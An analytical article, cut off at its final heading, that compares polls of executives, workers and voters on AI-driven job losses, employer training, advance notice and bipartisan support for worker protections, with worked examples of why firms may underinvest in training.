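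The prediction about entry-level roles has more support. Some of the UK firms that expected cuts were asked a follow-up question, and their executives said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Slower hiring especially hurts people looking for a first job. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives expected routine clerical work to shrink most, and many entry-level office jobs consist of such work. But executives do not all agree. Gomes told the panel that middle managers would be the first victims, because their main job is to pass information up and down the company. IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring, according to The Next Big Think, because it expects that cutting junior jobs now would leave it short of senior staff in five to ten years.

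In the same research, Yotzov and colleagues put identical questions to US employees, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years. Workers can therefore be more hopeful than executives about the number of jobs at their company while being less hopeful about their own finances.

### Why no company might move first

Rodney and Lunney attribute the third gap to a failure of coordination. "The conviction is individual. The inaction is institutional," they write, adding that without coordination "nobody moves first". On this view, leaders mean what they say, but a company that acts alone bears a cost that its competitors avoid. The Harris Poll likewise says that the disconnect "is not about values".

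The main evidence is that 88% of leaders agreed that individual companies cannot solve AI workforce readiness alone and that a coordinated national response is required. Kornbluh and Rodney call it remarkable that business agrees with the public on this. But the statement combines two claims. A leader who prefers action by states or industry groups might accept the first and doubt the second, and the poll offered no way to say so. The statement is also easy for executives to accept because it shifts responsibility from their companies to the government.

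Economics gives the explanation some independent support. Suppose a company can train a worker to use AI for $2,000, and gains $3,000 from the worker's higher productivity if the worker stays. If half of trained workers leave soon afterwards, the company gains an average of $1,500 per trained worker, which is $500 less than the training cost. More than two-thirds would have to stay for the company to profit from the training.

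When a trained worker leaves, the next employer receives the $3,000 gain. If every company trained its workers, each would lose half of them but replace them with workers trained by other companies, so each job would bring in $3,000 for a cost of $2,000. The table shows one company's expected gain or loss per job, assuming it does not have to pay trained workers more.

| | Other companies train | Other companies do not train |
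|---|---|---|
| This company trains | +$1,000 | −$500 |
| This company does not train | +$1,500 | $0 |

The companies would all be better off if they all trained workers, but each does $500 better by not training, whatever the others do. Even if every company started training on the same day, each would then save money by stopping and hiring workers trained elsewhere. The companies would therefore need a lasting arrangement, such as a levy on those that do not train or public money for those that do.

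The economist Gary Becker set out the basis of this argument in the 1960s. He distinguished specific training, which is useful only at the firm that provides it, from general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms. In a fully competitive labour market, other firms would offer a worker with general training a wage equal to the worker's full new value, so the employer would have to match that wage to keep the worker and would gain nothing from the training. Becker concluded that workers rather than employers would pay for general training, for example by accepting lower wages while they learned. Workers would then get too little training mainly when they could not afford it or borrow the money.

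Many employers do pay for general training. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) reviews theories that explain this by dropping the assumption of perfect competition. When trained workers earn less than their value to the employer, the employer keeps some of the gain from training. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (Acemoglu and Pischke) shows that minimum wages and union pay scales can have this effect by narrowing the differences between wages. If training raises a worker's output by $3,000 and pay by only $1,000, the employer has a reason to train because it keeps the other $2,000.

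Another model by Acemoglu and Pischke, in *Why Do Firms Train?*, comes closer to what the pollsters describe. It assumes that an employer knows more about its workers' abilities than other firms do, which makes it hard for a good worker to get a full-value offer elsewhere. The model has two self-sustaining states. In one, many workers quit, and employers have little power over wages and train very little. In the other, few workers quit and employers train a lot. An economy can therefore be stuck in the first state even though the second is possible. A temporary push that moved all companies together could then have a lasting effect, unlike in the invented example above.

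Public subsidies for training do not always help, even where companies train too little. Moen and Rosen, in *Does Poaching Distort Training?*, model a labour market in which workers take time to find jobs and firms take time to fill them. If a firm and its employees can coordinate, for example through long-term contracts, the firm provides the right amount of training. If they cannot, workers change jobs too often and firms train too little. But as long as the excessive turnover continues, the amount of training is still the best available, and a training subsidy makes people worse off overall. The model concerns coordination between a firm and its staff, whereas the pollsters want coordination across the country.

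Whether the argument applies to AI also depends on the cost of training. AI skills are largely general. Lisa Gevelber, who runs Google's training programme, told the panel that AI has become a professional skill everyone needs, and Google built its AI certificate around what large employers said they wanted. Workers can take such skills almost anywhere, but if a basic course costs $200 instead of $2,000 and still yields $3,000, the company makes money even when half the workers leave. Poaching is therefore likely to be worst for long, expensive retraining and a small problem for the basic training that most workers in the poll did not receive.

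Some large companies have moved first. The Next Big Think reports that Walmart is committed to AI training for all 2.1 million of its employees and that IKEA retrained customer service workers as interior design advisers. Gevelber named Verizon, Deloitte and Colgate-Palmolive among the companies that offer Google's certificate to their staff. These examples show that "nobody moves first" is an exaggeration, but they do not refute the coordination explanation, since companies differ in their costs and in how many workers they lose. Rodney and Lunney themselves describe such programmes as bets on a better long-term strategy.

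### Which policies the explanation fits

The argument about poaching applies to training, because a competitor can hire the trained worker, but not to advance notice, because no competitor gains when a company warns its own staff. A company that knows it will cut jobs next spring can tell the affected workers without waiting for its rivals or Congress.

Giving notice has other drawbacks for companies. Good workers may leave early, customers may worry, and investors may punish the first company to announce bad news. A law that applied to every company would reduce the risk from investors, because an announcement would no longer single anyone out. But most of the drawbacks would remain, so a coordination problem explains less of the inaction here, and even less of the silence about AI that workers reported. Donald Howard of the Irvine Foundation, which funds programmes for low-income workers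 in California, told the panel his organisation had promised staff that none of them would lose their job because of AI. He acknowledged that a foundation's finances make such a promise unusually easy.

A company that does an impact assessment pays for the study and may have to delay a profitable change, while a rival that skips the study saves the money. Executives who want to do the assessments could therefore sensibly prefer a rule that applies to every company. Portable benefits need coordination most, because a benefit can follow a worker only if the next employer or an outside fund will accept it. Wage insurance also works better with many contributors, since a company in trouble may lay off many people at once, when it can least afford to compensate them.

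The coordination explanation therefore predicts low participation for portable benefits and expensive training, and higher participation for notice. Testing this would take a participation figure for each policy.

### Cheap talk and investors

A less flattering explanation is that executives can express support in a survey without facing consequences or committing to anything, which economists call cheap talk. An executive who tells Harris in confidence that they support wage insurance doesn't have to pay a premium or upset shareholders.

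The pattern of answers is some evidence for this explanation. Of the six policies, tax incentives would probably give companies money, while mandatory assessments and notice requirements would restrict them. Yet leaders' support for the most and least popular policies differed by only 6 points. If leaders had weighed the effects on their companies, their support should have varied more. Leaders also appear at least as keen on the policies as the workers they would protect. Their lowest level of support for any policy was 82%, compared with 57% among workers. Such uniformly high support suggests that many leaders were endorsing the general idea of helping workers, or agreeing with whatever Harris put to them.

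The word "personally" invites leaders to judge the policies as citizens, so sincere answers could have produced the same pattern. If a government proposed a law, companies should welcome a rule that also binds their rivals if coordination is the obstacle, but stay silent or lobby against it if their leaders' support is insincere.

Pressure from investors is a third explanation. Dan Carol, a managing director at the Milken Institute, said in the Milken Institute-Harris Poll press release that leaders are caught between the need for quick financial results and the need to invest in their workers over many years. Suppose the $2,000 course yields $1,000 a year for three years and no worker leaves. The company gains $1,000 overall, but its profit falls by $1,000 in the first year. An executive whose bonus depends on that year's profit may cancel the course. No competitor has poached anyone, so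 an agreement among companies would not remove the temptation.

Investors can also reward announcements before there are any results. An article by the Wisconsin School of Business about executives at Fortune 500 companies reports that Starbucks' shares rose 2% after the company announced plans for an "AI Barista". A rise that small can have many causes, but executives who believe that investors reward such news have a reason to make more announcements. One executive called AI a business imperative and said a failed project could ruin their career.

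Investor pressure is the most direct explanation of the first gap because it encourages companies to exaggerate their progress. Gerzema named "the street" as a source of the pressure that 85% of leaders feel. Investor pressure can also contribute to the third gap by making training and other worker support look like a cost to postpone. If it is the main cause, listed companies should exaggerate more and participate less than private companies of the same size. Harris could test this by comparing the two groups among the 502 leaders it surveyed.

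## Whether other polls find the same agreement

Polls with random samples support the broadest part of the Milken finding, that Democrats and Republicans both want the government to protect workers as AI spreads. The parties differ more over how much harm AI will do, how strictly to regulate it and how much technology companies should pay.

### Polls with random samples

The poll closest to the Milken survey comes from the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint venture of the news agency and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. The margin of error was 2.9 points overall, 4.3 for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, counting independents with the party they lean toward.

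In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that protecting US workers should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. This is better evidence of agreement than the 83% who told Harris that readiness should transcend partisan politics, because AP-NORC asked people to rate importance instead of asking whether they agreed with a statement. People also rated some priorities much lower. About half rated promoting technological innovation as highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the poll published in Fortune. But people could rate every goal highly, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up to protect workers.

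Protecting workers can also differ from preparing them. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job loss, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. A law that kept human drivers in trucks would protect his job without preparing him for another. Someone who supported that law and someone who supported training him in another trade could both call protecting workers very important.

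The parties were further apart on the pace of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. That 22-point gap is well outside its margin of error of about 6 points. YouGov (2026) found a gap of only 5 points in a poll that ended on 1 June, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly. President Trump has since resisted calls to slow AI down, and some Republicans may have followed him. However, YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC recruits people differently, so comparing the two polls cannot show how much of the change was due to the president.

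Pew's results match AP-NORC's for the public as a whole. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, more people expected AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, both on themselves and on society. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said AI is advancing too quickly, 19% were content with the pace, 2% wanted it faster and 16% were unsure. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

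The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked specifically about jobs. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers two surveys from a probability panel, one of 1,330 adults in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July. Most respondents took part in both. In the summer survey, 58% expected AI to have a negative impact on employment and jobs over the next ten years, and 12% expected a positive one. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect a negative impact (66% against 50%), but Republicans who expected a negative impact still outnumbered those who expected a positive one by three to one.

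Fewer people feared for their own jobs. In the spring survey, 29% were very or somewhat worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. Another 30% were not working, so the share among people with jobs was about 41%. By the same calculation, it was 48% among working Democrats and 31% among working Republicans. The difference may partly reflect the jobs that Democrats and Republicans hold, but politics may also influence how people judge the same risk.

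Majorities of both parties also told Annenberg in the summer that the government had done too little to regulate AI (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans). Another 31% of Republicans thought the amount was about right, and 8% of all adults thought the government had done too much. The Republican share saying "too little" had risen from 53% in the spring, but a change of that size could be due to chance.

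The figures for independents are much less reliable. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, which covers the spring survey, reports that 72% of independents thought the government had done too little. The August report gives 61% for the same survey because Annenberg had changed how it sorted people into parties, which increased the number of independents from 115 to 162. The Milken figure of 83% for independents could also depend on how the poll defined them.

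Public support for a particular project or policy can also change quickly while the general view of AI stays stable. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% among all adults and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The share of adults who expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative went only from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. Many people did answer this question differently the second time, but their changes largely cancelled out.

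### Arguments against a policy

*AI Governance*, a post by the AI policy nonprofit Fathom, criticises standard polls for finding easy agreement. Almost everyone supports child safety or accountability in the abstract, and lawmakers learn little from another poll that shows this. Pollsters can make the questions harder by presenting the case against a policy or making people choose between two things they want.

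Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage risks, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, including majorities of both parties, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to prefer speed. The same voters disagreed about who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. When an Annenberg poll offered only the federal government and the states, 52% chose the federal government and a third were unsure.

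The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a group at the University of Maryland, ran a survey on AI in August 2025 that took about 20 minutes. It gave respondents background information, then arguments for and against each policy. The University of Maryland reports that 79% then favoured requiring decision-making AI programs to pass a government test before use, which would check for problems such as security flaws and biased decisions. Support was similar among Republicans (84%) and Democrats (81%), and overall support was almost the same as in 2024. This suggests that the parties' supporters can still agree after hearing arguments on both sides. But this policy concerns the safety of AI programs, and it would cost most respondents nothing directly.

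The largest test of economic policies comes from the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP). Its *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports a national survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research on 79 policies. They included job retraining, wage insurance, taxes on AI, "data dividends" and a national investment fund, as well as some policies unrelated to AI for comparison. *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity* lists David Shor, who heads Blue Rose Research, and Stef Feldman, a veteran of the Obama and Biden teams, among the people behind CSAIP.

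Respondents read a very short argument for a policy and another against it, then chose to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. CSAIP reports the result as net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. Since the two percentages add up to 100, a net score of +40 means 70% were in favour and 30% against, and +15 means 57.5% and 42.5%.

After the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents, 48 scored +15 or better, and the top dozen scored at least +40. Because these scores all come from after the arguments, they don't show how much support each policy lost. One sentence from an opponent is also a milder test than months of political advertising.

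Policies on the labour market and workforce development polled significantly better than those in CSAIP's other three groups, which were taxation, income support, and ownership and governance. CSAIP says that Americans strongly support retraining and compensation for workers affected by automation. It describes taxes and ownership schemes as the least familiar ways to respond to AI, which may partly explain why they polled worse.

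The Milken majorities look ordinary next to these results. The least popular of Harris's six policies had the support of 57% of workers, and 48 of CSAIP's 79 policies had slightly more support than that among the general public, even after an opposing argument. The comparison is rough because Harris may have allowed people to say they were unsure.

Mentioning AI did not seem to help a policy. CSAIP counted 48 policies that mention AI, of which 31 had majority support. Respondents had no undecided option, so the 61 policies with positive net support overall are also the ones with majority support. That means 30 of the 31 policies that do not mention AI must have had majority support. Many of the AI policies were probably unfamiliar taxes or ownership schemes, so the mention of AI may not be what put people off. But the public clearly did not back these policies just because they dealt with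 AI.

### CSAIP's "no consensus" and the Milken claim

The CSAIP and Milken-Harris surveys had much more similar results than the statements announcing them suggest. Both found majorities for a wide range of help for workers, and CSAIP concludes that Americans want an active government response and are open to many ways of providing it. Yet CSAIP's post opens by saying there is "no consensus about the policies that are needed" for an economy run on AI, less than four months after the Milken Institute and Harris announced a new consensus.

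The two organisations use the word differently. The Milken release uses it to mean a shared goal and majority support for several policies. CSAIP uses it to mean a set of policies large enough to deal with widespread displacement, and argues that public opinion is forming faster than anyone is designing such policies. Each meaning also suits the organisation's work. The Milken Institute is preparing proposals it hopes both parties will support, while CSAIP wants people to send it new ideas.

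The choice of policies probably also explains some of the difference. None of the six policies in the Milken poll is a new tax or gives the public a stake in AI companies. Harris found majorities for everything on its list partly because the list left out the kinds of policy that are hardest to win support for. The poll also did not address who would pay for community college, wage insurance and tax incentives.

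Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) illustrates how people can want action on AI without agreeing on what to do. In July, Verasight asked 1,000 adults to tick any of seven ideas that they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt. Only 8.7% ticked the option to do nothing, but the most popular idea, a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans, got just 39.9%. People tend to tick fewer items on a list than they would support if asked about each one, so the other 60% do not necessarily oppose the dividend. Still, the result suggests that few people have a favourite policy they would bring up themselves.

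### Workers or technology companies

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reports a more direct trade-off. In March 2026, the firm asked 6,594 people from online panels which of two priorities mattered more for the government as AI grows. The first was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI by funding new jobs and basic benefits such as health care, even if that limits US tech companies' profits. The second was to give those companies incentives to keep innovating and beat the rest of the world, even if they profit while eliminating US jobs.

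| Group | Help workers | Incentives for tech companies | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Harris voters | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| Swing voters | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Trump voters | 50% | 24% | 26% |

Voters for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, favoured workers by 52 points. Trump voters also favoured workers, but by half that margin, 26 points.

The 58% is well below the eight in ten who told AP-NORC that protecting workers was very important, but much of the gap comes from people who were not sure. Among those who made a choice, 74% put workers first, as did 68% of Trump voters in that group. Agreement was therefore lower when the question included a tradeoff, but it was still broad.

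The wording may have kept the number high, since most people will pick workers if the alternative sounds like enriching corporations. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, calls this a false choice. It argues that technology that raises productivity generally raises living standards too, so helping workers and helping companies need not conflict.

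ITIF is right that the choice was lopsided. The first option's drawback falls on tech companies' profits, while the second's falls on US workers. Few respondents own enough of a tech company to feel the first drawback, but most depend on a job. The question shows which side people take in a conflict between workers and tech companies, but not how much they would pay to help a stranger retrain. A fairer test of support for displaced workers would include a cost to respondents, such as higher taxes or prices.

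Another of ITIF's criticisms is weaker. ITIF accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with the idea that the economy is "rigged" before measuring their views, then treating the 64% who agreed as confirmation. But Blue Rose asked that question in December 2025, in a different survey from the March one about workers and tech companies. It also offered the opposite view, that things are mostly fair and hard work pays off, which about a quarter of respondents chose. The commentary in Blue Rose's report does repeatedly describe the system as rigged, which is a good reason to be careful with the report's conclusions but is little evidence of how people answered in March.

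The survey also has an openly partisan use, as the report ends with a chart of which topics in political videos most increase support for Democrats. ITIF calls the whole document Democratic messaging, but it accepts that public anxiety about AI and jobs is real, and it wants governments to do more for people who lose their jobs to technology. Blue Rose found that 79% of people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, almost the same as the share who told Harris that the government should start preparing transition programmes now. Neither question asked people to choose between workers and companies.

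### Jobs, cash and who should pay

Kornbluh and Rodney wrote in Fortune (2026) that workers want help with the transition rather than cash. The published Milken results did not test this, but Blue Rose did by asking what the government should put first when protecting Americans from AI job losses. Creating good-paying jobs was chosen by 54%, direct income support by 17% and neither by 15%. Most Trump voters (51%) and Kamala Harris voters (57%) chose jobs. The two groups disagreed more about the alternatives. Trump voters were nearly three times as likely to say that the government should not intervene (22% against 8%) and less likely to choose income support (13% against 21%).

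The jobs option had an unfair advantage because it promised that the government would "ensure" new jobs without explaining how or at what cost. Guaranteeing people good work is much harder for a government than sending them money. Still, the preference for jobs seems strong. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti describes a Blue Rose survey of 12,000 people about an imagined future in which AI and robots do almost all paid work. Respondents still preferred a guaranteed job to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

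Voters can prefer jobs and still support cash payments. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked voters in July about taxing AI companies to fund several programmes. Job training and job creation each had 74% support, and expanded unemployment insurance had 70%. A universal basic income came last, but 59% still supported it with AI companies paying for it. In Verasight's list, a payment to all Americans came first, although it was called a dividend and the list did not include a guarantee of good jobs.

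These answers depend heavily on details missing from the questions. The Argument, an online magazine that runs its own polls, found that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a basic income if AI did widespread damage. One of its journalists warned that support for a basic income depends on what people think it is, since $50,000 a year and $15,000 a year are very different policies. Someone who supports one could reject the other, either because $15,000 seems insulting or because $50,000 seems unaffordable.

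Blue Rose found that 55% wanted tech companies to be financially responsible for the jobs that AI eliminates, while 24% thought they should be able to profit as much as the market allows. Kamala Harris's voters favoured making companies responsible by 64% to 18%, and Trump voters by 46% to 30%. The parties seemed closer when Blue Rose asked which of two taxes should pay for a programme to protect workers. 50% of Trump voters and 47% of Harris voters chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI. The only alternative was a tax on personal fortunes above $50 million, which a third of Harris voters chose. Trump voters who wanted no new tax could only answer that they were not sure, so the 50% shows which tax they dislike less but is poor evidence that they want one.

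None of these questions were about help that respondents would have to pay for themselves. The money would come from AI companies or the very rich, or its source wasn't specified. The Milken poll has the same limitation, which matters most for expensive policies such as free community college and wage insurance.

### Where the parties agree and where they split

The table sorts the results by the size of the gap between the parties. The Blue Rose figures are for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

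| Opinion | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making AI should pass a government test before use | University of Maryland | 81% | 84% | 3 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (May–June) | YouGov | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Creating good jobs should come before income support or doing nothing | Blue Rose Research | 57% | 51% | 6 |
| AI will have a negative impact on jobs | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 66% | 50% | 16 |
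| Helping displaced workers matters more than incentives for tech companies | Blue Rose Research | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Tech companies should pay for jobs that AI eliminates | Blue Rose Research | 64% | 46% | 18 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast (September) | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 73% | 8% | 65 |

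The parties agree most on goals, on safety checks, on protecting workers (in the AP-NORC poll) and on the Milken statement about partisan politics. They agree less on questions that set workers against tech companies or ask whether the government has regulated enough. On those questions, more Republicans side with Democrats than against them, but a large minority are satisfied with current policy, favour the companies or are undecided. A bill on these matters could win support from Republican voters, but that support would not be assured.

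The parties disagree about some of the goals that compete with protecting workers. In AP-NORC's polling, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call growing the economy and competing with countries like China highly important, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm. A Republican who wants to protect workers may therefore oppose a law to do so if they think it would slow US companies down. Polls that ask about each goal separately would still count that person as part of the consensus on protecting workers.

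The parties split most widely when the question names politicians. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump of regulating AI. Among Democrats, 73% said better and 4% said worse, while among Republicans 8% said better and 68% said worse. The parties were slightly further apart on the economy, where 84% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said better, and fewer people thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same. The AI question measures loyalty to leaders more than views about AI, and a policy's content can matter more than its author, as Morning Consult found with the child tax credit.

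People are less partisan when they can reject both parties. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said neither could do a good job. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) also found only a small Democratic advantage in early October, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. Since neither party has a clear lead on the issue, neither would give up an advantage by supporting a bipartisan law, though either could also try to gain one.

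Blue Rose's experiments suggest that Democrats would gain support by attacking corporations and billionaires over AI. Between January 2025 and March 2026, it tested more than 1,000 political videos to measure how much each raised support for Democrats, and videos that made this attack worked better than those on other topics. One sample script claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. If such messages win votes, campaigns have good reason to use them, even when the public wants the issue kept out of partisan politics.

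Officials were also more divided than the Milken results would suggest. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Democrats supported retraining, wage subsidies and stronger safety nets more than Republicans did, and most of the officials opposed a universal basic income. Retraining is among the public's most popular responses to AI, but policymakers' party gap on it suggests that agreement between voters may not extend to policymakers.

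## What employers do, in other surveys and in records

Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies corporate behaviour, asks executives which kinds of help their companies offer, whereas the published Milken results give only a range across the six policies. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) covers 105 corporate leaders, about 100 institutional investors and 1,000 US adults, all surveyed in April 2026. The leaders were senior executives and board members at organisations with at least 500 employees.

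| Support for workers | Leaders whose companies provide it | Public who call it critical | Investors who call it critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training and skill development | 68% | 57% | 72% |
| Career counselling and transition support | 31% | | |
| Advance notice | 27% | 64% | 57% |
| Industry-wide fund for displaced workers | 13% | | |
| None of these | 23% | | |

More members of the public call advance notice critical than say the same of training, but the companies are far more likely to train staff than to warn them. Of the companies, 68% train staff and 23% do nothing, so only about 9% offer some other help without training.

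Even a random sample of 105 leaders would have a margin of error of close to 10 points, so the difference between 31% and 27% could easily be due to chance. The share reporting AI training fell from 80% in January to 68% in April, a drop that is borderline statistically significant if the January sample was about the same size. Just Capital found the leaders through Gerson Lehrman Group, which sells access to expert consultants, and executives who do such work may not be typical.

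Harris conducted the public part of the survey and interviewed only people who use AI or have some interest in it, which excluded about a fifth of the adults it approached. If none of the excluded adults considered notice critical, the 64% of respondents who did would represent 51% of all adults.

### Are there too few layoffs to need a programme?

Just Capital explains the low figures by saying that most companies have not built programmes for displaced workers because they have not cut enough jobs to need them. Its newsletter *23% of Execs Have No Plans for Displaced Workers* (2026) more cautiously calls this "one possible explanation". Only 19% of the leaders reported significant job cuts.

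This explanation fits the results for training and notice well. A company needs trained staff as soon as it buys AI tools, but it has no layoffs to announce until it plans some. The Milken pollsters' explanation, that nobody wants to move first, fits less well because it predicts less training and more notice than the poll found. The 68% for training is only weak evidence against it, since basic AI courses are cheap enough to be worth giving even if some workers leave. The 27% for notice is harder to explain that way. The pollsters' explanation does fit the result for the industry-wide fund, which had the lowest participation of all, because no company can set one up alone.

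McKinsey's surveys suggest that AI has caused fewer job cuts than executives expected. *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. *Americans worry capitalism won’t work for them in the AI era* (2026), by Just Capital's chief executive, Martin Whittaker, reports that 15% of leaders in Just Capital's autumn survey said they had made layoffs in the past 12 months, while 52% said they had redefined existing roles or moved people between them.

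A worldwide business survey by S&P Global found that AI had a slightly negative effect on employee numbers over the past year. The percentage of companies where AI raised employee numbers, minus the percentage where it lowered them, was −5 points. This would be the result, for example, if AI raised numbers at 10% of companies and lowered them at 15%. The measure counts companies rather than jobs, so it would be the same whether each shrinking company had lost five people or 5,000.

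But the lack of layoffs cannot fully explain the lack of preparation. A company can promise to give notice of cuts before it plans any, without spending anything until then. Many executives also expect cuts soon, with 39% in McKinsey's 2026 survey expecting AI to reduce headcount over the next year, up from the year before. Some may have decided to wait because of the earlier false alarm.

Just Capital reports that 22% of leaders expected large-scale job losses within two or three years, up from 13% in January. It describes this as a 70% jump, but the rise is 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance in samples of about 100.

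Cost does not seem to be a large obstacle for the typical company either. Just Capital asked what share of AI investment, excluding infrastructure, should go to supporting displaced workers. 58% of the public and 43% of investors said more than 5%, but only 17% of corporate leaders did. In the survey of financial executives by Baslandze and colleagues, the median large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and 5% of that is about $13. If the firm cut 0.7% of its jobs, the average large firms expected, it would have roughly $1,800 for each displaced worker, enough for a short course but not for months of lost wages. A company planning to replace a tenth of its staff would have only about $130 for each.

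If Just Capital is right, notice and transition support should be much more common at companies that have made significant cuts than at companies that have not. Its survey is too small to test this directly, because 19% of 105 leaders is only 20 people, and a percentage based on 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points.

### Training offered and training received

In the Milken survey, 22% of workers had received formal AI training from their employer in the past year, while 68% of the leaders Just Capital surveyed said their organisations provide it. Both figures can be accurate, because an executive can truthfully report a training programme that reaches only the marketing department, or an online course that most employees never open. The leaders also work for organisations with at least 500 employees, whereas many of the workers have smaller employers.

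Suppose that half of all workers work for employers of that size, and that 68% of those workers are at companies with a training programme. If half of the staff at those companies take part, 17% of all workers have been trained by a large employer. Smaller employers would then need to train only 10% of their workers to bring the total to 22%. These shares are invented, but they show that the two results can differ by 46 points even if executives answered truthfully.

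The Conference Board, a business membership organisation, asked leaders and workers the same question in a global survey of more than 900 people, published in December 2025. It found that 56% of leaders and 42% of workers thought their human resources department was providing enough AI training and support. The 14-point gap is evidence that leaders have a rosier view, but it is much smaller than the gaps that come from comparing answers to different questions. The workers surveyed were far from typical, since 91% said AI had already changed their tasks.

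Jobs for the Future (JFF), a workforce nonprofit, surveyed more than 3,000 Americans in November 2025. Its report, *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026), found that 37% of workers had received AI training at work, compared with 22% in the Milken poll. The JFF figure may include informal training, which the Milken figure leaves out. The share of workers whose employers offered AI training had risen from 31% in 2024, but the share who felt somewhat or very prepared to use AI in their jobs fell from 45% to 36%. Perhaps the courses were poor or didn't keep up with changes in the tools.

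JFF also found that 56% of workers had never been asked by their employer how AI tools should be used in their work. Another 19% had given feedback when asked, and 24% said they served on an AI committee or similar group. The 24% figure is hard to believe because only 38% of workers in the survey used AI at work, so there would be almost two-thirds as many committee members as AI users. Some people probably counted any team meeting about AI.

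Some of JFF's subgroup figures also contradict each other. JFF reports that 31% of people without a four-year degree had received training, but also that 34% of the women and 42% of the men in that group had. The figure for the whole group cannot be lower than the figures for both women and men. The overall findings may still be sound, but the breakdowns need checking.

In JFF's press release, *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing, and Employers Aren't Preparing Employees*, Reese (2026) describes the survey as showing that employers are not preparing employees with training or guidance. That is too sweeping, because more than a third of workers had received training, but it is accurate for the majority who had not.

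### Workers who do not use AI

Many of the workers without training may not use AI at all. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), a joint project with JFF and the Families and Workers Fund, surveyed more than 17,000 US workers. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of employees in the study used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work.

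The Census Bureau found a lower share of non-users, about 45%, perhaps because its list of tasks reminded people of uses such as having AI draft an email.

The Milken survey's figure for formal training, 22% of workers, looks better when compared with AI users alone. Gallup's results imply that 46% of workers have used AI at work. If everyone with formal training is among them, nearly half of users have been trained. The true share is lower, because some people must have had training without ever using AI. Still, saying that four in five workers lack formal training exaggerates the problem if half of all workers have nothing to be trained on yet. Workers who expect AI to take over their jobs might answer that they need help before they start using it.

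AI use is also more common in better jobs. Gallup counts a job as a "quality job" if it does well on measures such as fair pay, safety, opportunities for growth, influence over decisions and a predictable schedule. Among weekly AI users, 52% had quality jobs, compared with 32% of people who never used AI. About 41% of all workers had quality jobs, so roughly 36% of people in quality jobs used AI weekly, compared with 23% of people in other jobs.

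This does not show that AI made the jobs better. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, writes that AI users were already more likely to hold quality jobs. Gallup's definition of a quality job also includes opportunities to learn, so an employer that trains its staff well is more likely to have quality jobs whether or not it uses AI. If companies train mainly the people who use AI, their training will go mostly to workers who were already doing well. A company could then meet its executives' idea of readiness without helping the staff most at risk from automation.

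### Layoff notices in New York

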